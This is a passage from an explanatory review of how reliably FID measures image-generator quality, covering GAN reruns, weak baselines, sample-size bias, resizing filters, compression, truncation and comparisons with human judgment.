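In the first two rows, ProjectedGAN, whose discriminator uses features from a pretrained network, leads StyleGAN2-ADA on faces by 0.91 in the published scores. In the reruns it leads by only 0.10, or about 2.5%, which is too little to rank the two models from one run each.

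One cause turned out to be the number of GPUs. ProjectedGAN uses batch normalisation, which depends on the mean and spread of the activations. When training runs on several GPUs, the official code calculates them separately on each GPU, from that GPU's share of the batch. The original team used eight GPUs and Nowinowski and Krawiec used four, so with a batch of 64 images, each GPU would normalise over eight images in the original setup and 16 in the later one. Smaller groups make the statistics noisier, and this noise is known to help some networks generalise.

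Nowinowski and Krawiec rewrote this step so that four GPUs would behave like eight, but their best FID on churches was still 2.11, well above the published 1.59. They then scored the original team's released network with several versions of the official code, and it didn't reach the published FID either. Retraining can't explain that second gap, so either the released network or the scoring must differ from what was used in the paper.

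Shorter training probably explains the gap for StyleGAN-XL. Its inventors trained each stage until FID stopped falling and gave no fixed length for the 64-pixel stage. Nowinowski and Krawiec stopped after 10 million images and suspect that the original budget was much larger. Their FID of 2.24 therefore isn't evidence that the original 1.51 was wrong.

StyleNAT, a GAN built on transformers, reproduced well on faces but not on churches. The public code was missing the configuration file for churches. Nowinowski and Krawiec asked StyleNAT's authors for help and got useful answers, but still couldn't match the published result and dropped that comparison. They report similar failures with several other public code bases and say the mistakes may have been their own.

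Whether their new method looks like an advance depends on which of the table's two baselines one uses. With the method, ProjectedGAN scores 1.91 on churches, which beats the rerun at 2.11 but not the published 1.59. StyleGAN-XL with the method scores 2.02 on ImageNet, again better than the rerun and worse than the published score. The rerun is the right baseline for judging whether the method helps, because both models then share the same software, hardware and training length. A claim to the best score on the dataset should use the published score as its baseline.

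### Weak baselines

A baseline is weak when the older method scores worse in a comparison than it could, which makes the new method look better than it is, even if nobody intended that. Sometimes the weak score comes from another paper. Hashim and colleagues compared their IGAN with a BigGAN that had an FID of 22.77 and an Inception Score of 38.05. The same scores appear in *StudioGAN* for a BigGAN trained on batches of 256 images instead of the original 2,048. The original recipe had an FID of 8.7, and when Kang's group retrained the small-batch version, they got 16.36. The IGAN table therefore used one of the weakest BigGAN scores available, in addition to comparing different tasks.

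*EmbeddGAN* replaces the discriminator with a network that maps each image to a list of numbers, and trains that network to place real images far from generated ones. Caldwell's group compared this method with reruns of three older GANs.

| Dataset | FID of SN-GAN | FID of WGAN-GP | FID of DCGAN | FID of EmbeddGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.87 | 47.66 | 41.92 | 50.89 |
| CelebA | 23.97 | 30.67 | 37.30 | 32.09 |
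| MNIST | 7.96 | 9.71 | 6.63 | 6.59 |

On CIFAR-10, EmbeddGAN beats SN-GAN by ten points. But SN-GAN's score in that comparison, 60.87, is about twice the 29.3 published for SN-GAN with a similar plain network, and almost four times the 15.66 that Kang's group got when they retrained that version. The residual version of SN-GAN scored 21.7 as published and 9.51 when retrained, but it is a less suitable comparison because it uses a different network.

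The experimental setting explains part of this. Caldwell's group gave all three older methods the same small networks, modelled on DCGAN, with one learning rate and one set of optimiser settings. They trained for 500 epochs and reported the final network's score. They computed FID from 50,000 images with a library that resizes images differently from the original code, so their scores and the older ones may not be on quite the same scale. As in the BOLT-GAN comparison, the methods shared settings but weren't necessarily equally well tuned, so the result doesn't show how well SN-GAN performs with settings chosen for it.

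Caldwell and colleagues openly state that well-tuned versions of these baselines typically score between 21 and 40 on CIFAR-10. None of the four methods reaches that range. They claim only that EmbeddGAN is competitive, and DCGAN and WGAN-GP both beat it on that dataset. The 60.87 becomes misleading if a later paper copies it into its own table as "SN-GAN on CIFAR-10" without the setting.

On CelebA, SN-GAN scores 23.97, the best of the four and within the range of 10 to 30 that Caldwell's group cite for it. A serious coding error would probably have spoiled this result as well as the one on CIFAR-10, so more likely the shared settings suit SN-GAN on faces but not on CIFAR-10. EmbeddGAN's designers also tried their model on CelebA with and without each of two stabilising techniques, and its FID ranged from 29.29 with both to 179.21 with only one of them. The paper describes no similar search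 for the baselines. EmbeddGAN's ten-point lead over SN-GAN on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that its objective is better. Its eight-point loss on CelebA deserves more weight because the SN-GAN baseline is sound there.

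## How much does the score of one trained model depend on how it is measured?

Changing how a model is measured can affect its score more than retraining it. A BigGAN trained on ImageNet scored 8.54, 10.23 or 10.86 with the same weights, depending on where its normalisation layers took their statistics from. The FID of a StyleGAN2 trained on faces rose from 2.98 to 7.45 when the scoring code shrank the generated images with one software library and the real photographs with another. Retraining with a new random seed usually changes FID by a few percent.

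### The number of generated images

A generator can produce unlimited images, but FID uses only N of them. The measured means and covariances are therefore slightly wrong, and on average these errors raise FID. For example, a perfect generator has a true FID of 0, and because FID can't be negative, errors in the measured statistics can only raise its score.

The same happens with an imperfect generator. Take a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the images the generator could make, and mean μ_w over the real photographs. The average μ̂ over N generated images misses μ by a random error with variance σ²/N, so the expected value of the first term in FID is

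$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\mu - \mu_w)^2\right] = (\mu - \mu_w)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The extra σ²/N is the bias, which shrinks as N grows and is larger for a generator whose images vary more. The covariance term adds its own bias and requires estimating about 2.1 million distinct numbers instead of 2,048.

In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed that the bias of the score is K/N plus much smaller terms, where N is the number of images scored and K depends on the generator. Two generators scored on the same number of images can therefore have different biases. They plotted FID against 1/N for several GANs, including StyleGAN and BigGAN, and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. Those models generate different kinds of image, so their slopes aren't directly comparable. But two separately trained DCGANs with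 the same architecture also had different slopes, and which one scored better depended on N.

For example, suppose the measured FID is the true value plus c/N, and that model A has a true FID of 5.0 and c = 20,000, while model B has a true FID of 5.5 and c = 10,000.

| Images generated | FID of A | FID of B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 6.5 | B |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Tie |
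| 50,000 | 5.4 | 5.7 | A |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.5 | A |

A paper that used 10,000 images would rank the two models wrongly, even though it measured both the same way. Repeating the measurement would not reveal the mistake, because the bias is the same each time. When Chong and Forsyth scored a StyleGAN 50 times with 50,000 images each time, the scores had a mean of 4.33 and a standard deviation of only 0.04, but that standard deviation measures how much the score varies between repeats, not how biased it is.

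Chong and Forsyth conclude that FIDs from a finite number of images should never be used to compare generators, while Lucic and colleagues held that comparisons are sound when samples are large. Which view is right depends on the size of the gap between the scores. At 50,000 images, the biases of A and B differ by 0.2, which can reverse the order of two models only if their true scores are less than 0.2 apart. A difference that small could not reverse the order of BigGAN, at 6.95, and CAT, at 1.56. But CAT's 1.56 and Drifting's 1.54 are only 0.02 apart, and a difference of 1,000 in c could create or hide that gap.

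Small samples also make flaws hard to detect. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, compared the FID between two samples of real ImageNet photographs at 64 pixels with the FID between real photographs and the output of a trained diffusion model. The second should be higher, but it took more than 10,000 images to separate the two cases reliably. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix doesn't have full rank, so some combinations of features appear not to vary at all.

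### Estimating the score for unlimited images

Because the measured points lie almost on a straight line, extending that line gives an estimate of the score for an unlimited sample. Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images, computed FID on 15 subsets of different sizes, the smallest with 5,000 images, and fitted a line to the scores as a function of 1/N. Their estimate, FID∞, is the line's value at 1/N = 0. To check the method, they used 50,000 images to predict the FID for 100,000, and the predictions closely matched the measured values. Replacing the generator's random inputs with Sobol sequences, which spread points more evenly, made the scores slightly less noisy.

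The simplest version of the method needs only two measurements. It splits a model's images into two samples, one third and two thirds of the total, then doubles the FID of the larger sample and subtracts the FID of the smaller. With 30,000 images per model, this gives 2 × 6.0 − 7.0 = 5.0 for model A, which is the true value, and 2 × 6.0 − 6.5 = 5.5 for model B. The method ranks the models correctly, whereas comparing their FIDs directly at 20,000 images gives a tie.

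*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) proved how fast the error of each method shrinks. The proof assumes that the features are exactly Gaussian and that the statistics of the real images are known. The table gives the worst-case error for n images and d features, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Error from chance | Error from bias |
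|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FID | √(d/n) | d²/n |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) | d³/n² |
| Relative Taylor Debiasing | √(d/n) | No larger than the error from chance |

For ordinary FID, the bias is therefore a much bigger problem than chance. In the worst case, the number of images has to grow with d², which is about 4.2 million for Inception's 2,048 features. For FID∞ it grows with d^1.5, or about 93,000. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the methods scale, not exactly how many images are required.

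Chen and colleagues introduced Relative Taylor Debiasing, which first roughly estimates the covariance matrix from a small batch of images. It then writes the remaining error in the formula as a series of correction terms and estimates each term from separate batches, so that the errors in one batch don't affect the next. They also proved that no method can beat its error rate.

Real models are evidently far from the worst case. A measured FID is roughly the true FID plus the bias, and the true FID can't be negative, so a model that scores 1.05 on 50,000 images has a bias of about 1.05 at most. A bias of that size would matter little in old comparisons, where models were many points apart, but it could make up a large part of the latest scores, which are near 1.

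Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators. The true FID of these models is unknown, so they used two corrected estimates from 300,000 images as reference values. These agreed closely, while ordinary FID was noticeably higher in some settings even with that many images. With 50,000 images and Inception features, Relative Taylor Debiasing had the lowest average error. A refined version of the extrapolation that also cancels the next term of the bias was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. The test is not fully independent, because the reference values came from two of the methods being compared.

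### The reference photographs

The real images are also a finite sample, which adds its own bias. Lucic and colleagues compared 10,000 photographs from the test set with 10,000 drawn from the training set, averaged over 50 draws, and measured floors of 5.19 for CIFAR-10 and 2.27 for CelebA. Both sets contain real photographs of the same kind, so the true distance is close to zero and nearly all of the 5.19 is bias from the two finite samples.

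Recent CIFAR-10 scores are measured differently, usually by comparing 50,000 generated images with the 50,000 training photographs, so StyleGAN-XL's 1.85 and R3GAN's 1.96 are not directly comparable with the 5.19 for real photographs. If the bias is inversely proportional to the number of images in each set, using five times as many on each side would reduce 5.19 to about 1.0. By this rough estimate, fresh real photographs would still score almost a point better than both GANs.

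The score also depends on whether the generated images are compared with training or test photographs. A "memory GAN" that returned each training photograph once would get an FID of 0 against the training set, but against the test set it would score only about as well as fresh real photographs. A low score against the training set can therefore partly reflect copying, which brings no extra benefit when the test set is used.

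Lucic's group used only 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images in its tuning study, which probably also added about five points to each CIFAR-10 score. That is far too little to explain why its WGAN-GP scored 55.8 and the one trained by Heusel and colleagues scored 24.8.

Kang and colleagues found that many GAN papers don't specify which part of the dataset they used as the reference. Dhariwal and Nichol (*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, 2021) note that some papers used arbitrary subsets of the training photographs that others can't easily obtain. So they rescored competing models from public images or networks whenever they could, using the same codebase for all of them and the entire training set as the reference.

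### Shrinking the images

When the scoring code shrinks a face from 1,024 pixels on each side to the 299 that the Inception network takes, each new pixel replaces about 12 old ones. A good filter widens with the amount of shrinking, so that each new pixel is a weighted average of all the pixels it replaces. A filter of fixed width uses only a few of them, which causes aliasing: smooth edges and fine hair turn into jagged noise.

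Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found this fault in the commonly used FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch, but not in the Python imaging library PIL. They measured its effect in three ways, using the FFHQ portraits and one trained StyleGAN2. First they compared the real photographs with themselves, shrinking one copy with PIL's bicubic filter and the other with a different filter. Next they shrank the real photographs with PIL's bicubic filter and the generated images with each of the other filters. Finally they shrank the real and generated images with the same filter.

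| Filter | Adapts its width? | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, real photographs always bicubic | StyleGAN2, same filter for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | Yes | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | Yes | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | No | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | No | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel | No | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

The third column should contain only zeros, because the photographs are the same. Switching to the TensorFlow or PyTorch filter was enough to produce an FID higher than StyleGAN2's own score. The mistake in the fourth column is easy to make, because teams often download ready-made statistics for the real photographs and then process their own images with whatever library they have.

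In the last column, the filters matter much less, but the faulty ones give better scores. The effect was larger on MetFaces, a small set of faces from artworks, where StyleGAN2 scored 65.32 with the bicubic filter and 57.45 with TensorFlow's. Parmar and colleagues take this as a sign that proper shrinking makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated images. A team that switches to the better filter will get a worse score and will compare badly with older papers that used the faulty ones.

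The filter can also change which model a team selects. Parmar's group used both kinds of filter to score checkpoints of a model that turns pictures of horses into zebras, and the best-scoring checkpoint could differ between the two. The same happened when they compared several versions of StyleGAN2 trained on only 2,000 faces.

Parmar and colleagues released clean-fid, which uses the bicubic filter from PIL. Kang and colleagues agree that the filter must adapt its width but prefer the bilinear one. They reasoned that the best filter is the one that lets the network recognise images most accurately, so they shrank real ImageNet photographs to 128 pixels and enlarged them again with different filters. Inception classified 72.03% correctly with the bilinear filter, 71.84% with the bicubic one and 67.88% with the nearest-pixel one. At 256 pixels, the bicubic filter was slightly ahead. The differences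 between bilinear and bicubic are too small to settle the question, and accurate classification doesn't guarantee a better quality score. The choice hardly matters if both sets of images go through the same filter (2.98 and 2.99 in the table), but using bilinear for one set and bicubic for the other adds a full point to the score.

The Inception Score depends on the filter too. At 128 pixels, the same real photographs scored 182.57 with the bilinear filter and 167.06 with the nearest-neighbor filter.

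Filters also matter before training, when researchers shrink a dataset. Parmar's group reduced FFHQ to 256 pixels in four ways and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The scoring was identical, but the average FID was 6.21 with PIL's bicubic filter, 5.13 with PyTorch's and 4.82 with the nearest pixel. The networks differ as well as the measurement, because they learned from different pictures, but a table would list all of them under "FFHQ, 256 pixels".

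### Saving the images

Networks produce pixel values with many decimals, while ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding correctly changes FID by less than 0.01, according to Parmar and colleagues. Kang's group found a more harmful conversion in some popular GAN software, which handled the values incorrectly when it packed the training photographs into a single file. One possible mistake is to drop the decimals instead of rounding, which slightly darkens the pictures.

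JPEG compression has a far bigger effect. It discards fine detail and some colour information that people barely notice. When Parmar's group saved the 256-pixel FFHQ portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, the FID between these files and the uncompressed originals was about 21, even though the two sets look the same to the eye.

Compression can even improve a score. LSUN's photographs of churches were already JPEG files when researchers received them, so they contain traces of compression. A StyleGAN2 trained on them reproduced these traces only partly and had an FID of 4.00 when Parmar's group saved its images without loss. Saving the same images as JPEG files at quality 87 lowered the FID to 3.48, a 13% improvement. On FFHQ, whose photographs have no such traces, compression only made the score worse.

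The improvement of 0.52 is as large as the unexplained gap between ProjectedGAN's published score on churches, 1.59, and the 2.11 that Nowinowski and Krawiec got when they reran it. File formats could produce a gap of that size, but there is no evidence that they caused this one.

### Where the normalisation statistics come from

Some GANs, including BigGAN, use batch normalisation in the generator. During training, the mean and variance for this step come from the current batch of images. A finished generator can use moving averages recorded during training, compute the values afresh from each batch it generates, or use "standing statistics". Brock and colleagues obtained standing statistics by running the finished generator on many batches of random inputs, typically 100, and storing the combined mean and variance.

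They avoided the recorded statistics because BigGAN generates images with an average of its weights over the course of training, and statistics recorded with the weights before averaging fit poorly. They also avoided fresh statistics, because each image would then depend on which other images were in its batch, and the score would change with the batch size and the number of processors.

Kang's group measured the effect on trained BigGANs. The first four columns are for ImageNet at 128 pixels.

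| Source of the statistics | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall | FID on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 10.23 | 100.69 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 4.65 |
| Each generated batch | 10.86 | 87.62 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 4.12 |
| Standing statistics | 8.54 | 98.51 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 4.16 |

On ImageNet, the highest FID is 27% above the lowest, a difference of 2.32 points. That is about seven times the standard deviation that Brock's group found between training runs of the full BigGAN, and much larger than many gaps between methods. For example, the GAN ReACGAN scored 8.19 in the same benchmark, only 0.35 better than BigGAN with standing statistics. The best choice of statistics also varies by metric and dataset. The moving average gives the highest Inception Score on ImageNet, and fresh statistics give a slightly lower FID on CIFAR-10.

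### Truncation

Researchers can also change the random inputs after training. BigGAN is trained on inputs drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Brock's group truncated these inputs by redrawing every number farther from 0 than a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.5, for example, keeps only numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, which make up 38% of ordinary draws. Inputs near 0 were the most common in training, and the generator works best with them, so truncation makes each picture look better but makes the pictures more alike.

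As the threshold falls, FID usually improves at first because the images get cleaner, then becomes much worse as variety disappears. The Inception Score keeps rising for longer because, for a class-conditional model, it doesn't penalise similar images within a class. Brock and colleagues therefore found it unclear how to compare their models with older ones, so they reported results at several settings. These are their results at 256 pixels for BigGAN and for BigGAN-deep, which has four times as many layers.

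| Truncation | BigGAN, FID | BigGAN, Inception Score | BigGAN-deep, FID | BigGAN-deep, Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 142.3 | 6.9 | 171.4 |
| Set for the best FID | 7.7 | 178.0 | 7.0 | 202.6 |
| Set to match the Inception Score of real photographs | 9.3 | 233.1 | 8.1 | 232.5 |
| Set for the highest Inception Score | 25 | 291 | 27 | 317 |

BigGAN's FID ranges from 7.7 to 25 with no change to the network. BigGAN-deep has the lower FID in the first three rows, but BigGAN at its best setting (7.7) beats BigGAN-deep at the setting that matches real photographs (8.1). BigGAN-deep's 7.0 in the second row is odd, since the best setting shouldn't score worse than no truncation. The search may have left out the untruncated case, but the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

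Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that this ability to trade variety for quality was one of two reasons GANs were ahead of diffusion models. They used guidance to give diffusion models the same ability. Comparing a truncated GAN with an unguided diffusion model, or an untruncated GAN with a guided diffusion model, is therefore partly a comparison of sampling settings.

### Choosing the best of several measurements

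Even with all these settings fixed, a team can score its model several times and report the lowest result, but this improves the score only slightly. With the standard deviation of 0.04 that Chong and Forsyth found for StyleGAN, the lowest of ten measurements would on average be 4.27 instead of 4.33.

Choosing among procedures can improve a score more. In their comparison of GANs with diffusion and other models on ImageNet, Kang and colleagues shrank the photographs with three filters and kept whichever gave each model the best Fréchet distance. This was bilinear for BigGAN at 256 pixels, bicubic for the guided diffusion model ADM-G at 128 pixels, and Lanczos, a third adaptive filter, for StyleGAN-XL. The choice is defensible, because the best filter is probably the one the model's developers used to prepare their training data, and a model shouldn't score worse because its training pictures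 were shrunk differently. But it means that the models in one table were compared with slightly different reference images.

### Which BigGAN scored 6.95?

BigGAN at 256 pixels is the oldest entry in most ImageNet tables, usually with an FID of 6.95. The original paper's results include eight FIDs at this size, and none of them is 6.95. Its introduction gives 8.1, which is BigGAN-deep's FID when truncation is set to match the Inception Score of real photographs.

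The 6.95 is Dhariwal and Nichol's own measurement of BigGAN-deep, for which they also report a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28. Kang and colleagues also list 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, and 7.75 for the ordinary BigGAN. Later papers dropped the word "deep". The GAT paper by Hyun and colleagues lists "BigGAN" at 6.95 with 112 million parameters. According to Kang's group, that is the size of BigGAN-deep, while the ordinary BigGAN has 164 million. The BigGAN row in the ImageNet table above therefore also describes BigGAN-deep.

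The 6.95 and the original 6.9 probably come from different kinds of images, even though the scores nearly match. The 6.9 is an average over at least three training runs without truncation, with an Inception Score of 171.4. The BigGAN-deep images that Kang's group scored at 6.95 had an Inception Score of 224.46. In the original results, that falls between the Inception Scores at the setting with the best FID and the setting that matches real photographs, so the images were probably truncated. The low recall in Dhariwal and Nichol's measurement also suggests truncation. The original paper's FIDs for those two settings are 7.0 and 8.1, and a different network or different scoring code could easily account for the small remaining gap.

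Kang's group reported a recall of 0.38 and Dhariwal and Nichol reported 0.28, although both give the same FID to two decimals. Recall depends on how many images and neighbours the calculation uses, so the two groups may have scored similar images with different settings.

These differences don't affect the top of the table, where ADM-G (4.59) and the 2026 GANs beat every version of BigGAN at every truncation setting. Lower down, they can change the order. Hyun's table lists iMM-XL/2, a one-step model that runs its network twice per image because it uses guidance, at 7.77. That is worse than BigGAN-deep's 6.95, almost equal to the 7.75 that Kang's group measured for the ordinary BigGAN, and better than the 8.7 that Brock's group reported for the ordinary BigGAN without truncation.

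## Does a lower FID mean better images?

A large drop in FID usually means better images, but a small one often doesn't. FID is least reliable for comparing different kinds of model. In a 2026 benchmark, the GAN StyleGAN-XL had a lower FID than a 50-step diffusion model (2.09 against 3.36), but scored far worse than it when the same formula used features from a newer network. On ImageNet, the best models now have lower FIDs than real photographs outside the training set, and some of these models were trained to lower their FID.

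### What FID gets right

FID rises sharply when a generator leaves out whole kinds of image. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real ImageNet photographs in place of generated ones. A set of 50,000 photographs spread evenly over all 1,000 classes had an FID of 0.76. With the same number of photographs from only 500 classes, FID was 7.80, and with 100 classes it was 35.46. FID also rose, to 26.64, when all the classes were present but a tenth of them supplied 90% of the photographs, whereas recall improved slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740.

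FID can detect missing classes with very little data. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared FID with seven other measures on samples of 200 images each. When one sample lacked two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a test based on FID detected the difference in 93% of trials, more often than any of the others. Heusel's group had already shown that FID rises with noise, blur and other visible damage, so FID detects both missing classes and visibly damaged images, the two gross failures that plagued early GANs.

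There is also some evidence that FID rankings don't depend on the Inception network in particular. Lucic's group recomputed FID with features from VGG, and the two rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.9. However, VGG was trained on the same ImageNet classes as Inception, so the result is stronger evidence about the choice of architecture than about the choice of training data.

FID's other advantage is that nearly every image generator since 2017 has an FID score. A new metric has no scores for older models, and calculating them requires each model's images or trained network, which not every group released.

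### A score built on ImageNet's classes

FID uses the 2,048 features that the Inception network computes just before it classifies an image. A single linear layer turns these features into scores for the 1,000 classes, so two sets of images with similar features get similar labels, and the reverse is nearly true.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2023) showed that FID can fall without the images looking better. FID uses a network trained on ImageNet, which has no class for human faces, so the network labels a portrait by whatever else is in it, such as a bow tie or a seat belt. Heat maps showed that the pixels with the most influence on FID were often in such objects rather than in the face. The researchers then generated many more images than they needed and selected a subset in which each label was as common as among the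 real photographs. FID fell substantially, although the generator was the same and the selected images looked no better.

A discriminator built on ImageNet-trained features can produce a similar distortion by accident. ProjectedGAN passes every image through a network trained to recognise ImageNet's classes, and its discriminator receives only the resulting features. These resemble Inception's features because both networks were trained on the same labels. Training therefore pushes the generator towards the statistics that FID measures and leaves faults uncorrected if they barely affect those features. Kynkäänniemi's group give the example of FastGAN, a small GAN that matched StyleGAN2's FID when trained with ImageNet features, although people judged its images to be worse.

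### The same GANs under an untrained network

One way to check for this bias is to compute FID with a network whose weights are random. Such a network wasn't trained on ImageNet, so a GAN can't gain from having learned ImageNet's classes. Nowinowski and Krawiec did this in their 2026 reruns with five random networks, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation across them.

| Dataset | Model | FID | FID with an untrained network |
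|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.00 | 1.58 ± 0.11 |
| FFHQ | ProjectedGAN | 3.90 | 79.3 ± 7.6 |
| FFHQ | StyleNAT | 2.17 | 6.31 ± 0.55 |
| LSUN churches | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.60 | 2.73 ± 0.18 |
| LSUN churches | ProjectedGAN | 2.11 | 5.7 ± 1.3 |

On faces, ProjectedGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA have nearly the same FID, but ProjectedGAN's distance under the untrained network is 50 times as large. On churches, the two measures rank the models in opposite order. ProjectedGAN's FID is less than half of StyleGAN2-ADA's, but its distance under the untrained network is about twice as large.

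The check can show that two sets of images differ. If ProjectedGAN's faces had the same distribution as the photographs, any fixed network, trained or not, would give both sets the same statistics. A distance of 79.3 is far too large to be chance, so the faces differ systematically from the photographs in a way that ordinary FID barely detects.

But a distance computed with an untrained network can't show what is wrong with the images, or whether anyone would notice. The network hasn't learned to recognise eyes or hair. It responds to colours, edges and textures, so a faint tint or a repeating pattern could produce a large distance even if the pictures look fine. A small distance doesn't mean that the pictures are good, either.

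It also can't prove that the pretrained discriminator is to blame. Nowinowski and Krawiec's method uses a second ImageNet-trained network during training to compare the generator's images with those from a running average of the generator. This made training rely even more on ImageNet features, yet ProjectedGAN's distance on faces fell from 79.3 to 14.1. When they compared raw pixels instead, StyleGAN2-ADA's FID improved from 4.00 to 3.46, but its distance under the untrained network worsened from 1.58 to 4.51. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same GAN with and without a pretrained discriminator and ask people to judge the images.

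### What people think of the images

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues made the largest comparison of FID with human judgment and summarized the result in their title, *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (2023). They collected images from 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ and LSUN bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether images were real or generated. The researchers rated a model as more realistic the more often participants mistook its images for real ones.

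None of the 17 metrics the group tested agreed closely with the participants. People found the images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID often ranked GANs level with them or ahead. Stein's group checked whether the GANs were making up for less realistic images with more variety, but measures of diversity didn't explain the disagreement. The group attributed it partly to the Inception features.

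They proposed keeping the formula but replacing the network with DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled photographs. Its features describe more of an image than what helps to name the main object. In the 2026 benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, this change reverses some rankings. StyleGAN-XL has a better FID than the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 run for 50 steps (2.09 against 3.36), but a worse DINOv2 distance (318 against 169). BigGAN likewise has a better FID than the one-step model iMM (6.67 against 8.11), but a worse DINOv2 distance (743 against 384).

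But switching to DINOv2 may only change which models the metric favors. REPA, a technique for training diffusion models, aligns the model's internal features with those of DINOv2. It halves the DINOv2 distance of SiT-XL/2, from 151 to 76. FID also improves, from 1.74 to 1.03, so the gain is probably real, but neither DINOv2 distance for REPA nor Inception-based FID for ProjectedGAN is a neutral measure.

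### Means and covariances are not enough

The formula also uses only means and covariances, a weakness that a better network doesn't fix. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until the means and covariances of their Inception features were close to those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 other real photographs.

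The numbers are so high because 512 images are far too few for FID. The comparison is also a little unfair to the photographs, because the noise was fitted to the same images that served as the reference, including their chance quirks, and the other photographs were not. In a fairer experiment, Chen built a set of artificial features that fell into two clusters but had the same mean and covariance as the features of CIFAR-10 photographs in general, not of one sample. With 25,000 items in each set, the artificial features had an FID of 2.00 and real ones had 1.99. The artificial features didn't score better than real ones, but FID couldn't distinguish the two.

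A simpler trick lowers the FID of an ordinary generator. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left the weights of a one-step model, pMF-B, unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern to add to every image. The best pattern lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 but left visible specks all over the images. That drop of 0.75 is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in recent ImageNet tables.

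Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues proposed a metric without this restriction, called CMMD, in *Rethinking FID* (2024). It replaces the Inception features with those of CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, and the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[k(x,x')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y,y')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(x,y)\right], \qquad k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma\right)$$

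Here x and x′ are the features of two real images, y and y′ are the features of two generated images, and k measures similarity, falling from 1 towards 0 as two images' features move apart. If the real and generated distributions are the same, a real image is on average as similar to a generated one as to another real one, so the terms cancel. With this k, they cancel only in that case. Jayasumana's group compared two versions of a text-to-image model, one of which stopped refining its images early. The version that stopped early had the better FID, but human raters preferred the other, which also had the better CMMD.

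CMMD has a setting that FID lacks, the width σ. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, object that a badly chosen width makes CMMD much less sensitive, so it needs far more images to detect a difference. Maximum mean discrepancy, the distance CMMD uses, can also be manipulated. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and invisibly altered them so that their Inception features approached the mean and covariance of real photographs. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, and the maximum mean discrepancy, which can't be zero for such a set, fell to 12.2%. CMMD's CLIP features might have been harder to manipulate than the Inception features used in this test.

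### Copies

A "memory GAN" that returns its training photographs gets a very good FID. Vashist's group found that a random 50,000 of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs had an FID of 0.85 against the full set, lower than that of any GAN in the tables above. With just 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the training set, each repeated five times, the FID was still only 3.47, about half of BigGAN's and low enough to have led the field in 2021.

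Stein's group found that generators memorise training images on CIFAR-10, which is small and simple, but found no clear sign of this on ImageNet. They also tested metrics designed to detect copying and concluded that none could distinguish it from other faults, such as covering too little of the data. A low FID on CIFAR-10 therefore needs a separate check for copies, and there isn't yet a standard one.

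### Scores lower than those of real photographs

ImageNet includes 50,000 validation photographs that are not in its training set. Gao's group lists the FID of these photographs against the training set as 1.68. Many generators now score lower than these real photographs, including TDAC at 1.05 and CAT, a GAN, at 1.56.

These scores don't show that the images are more realistic than photographs. About half of the 1.68 is bias from the limited number of images, since even 50,000 training photographs score 0.85. The rest presumably reflects slight differences between the two collections. A generator learns from the training set and can reproduce its peculiarities, which new photographs don't share.

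The results are very different with other networks. Gao and colleagues report FD-r6, which divides a model's Fréchet distance by that of the validation photographs and averages this ratio over six networks. The photographs score 1 by definition. Drifting, whose FID of 1.53 is better than theirs, has an FD-r6 of 10.92, so it is on average about 11 times as far from the training set as they are.

The latest scores are also close to the lowest that FID can measure. In the tests by Vashist's group, random sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 training photographs had FIDs of 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85. These numbers are almost exactly inversely proportional to the size of the set, so a set of 100,000 should have an FID of about 0.42. Two generators in the same benchmark reached 0.39 on 100,000 images, which is slightly better than a perfect generator would be expected to score, so at this level a lower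 FID can't mean better images.

### Training on the metric

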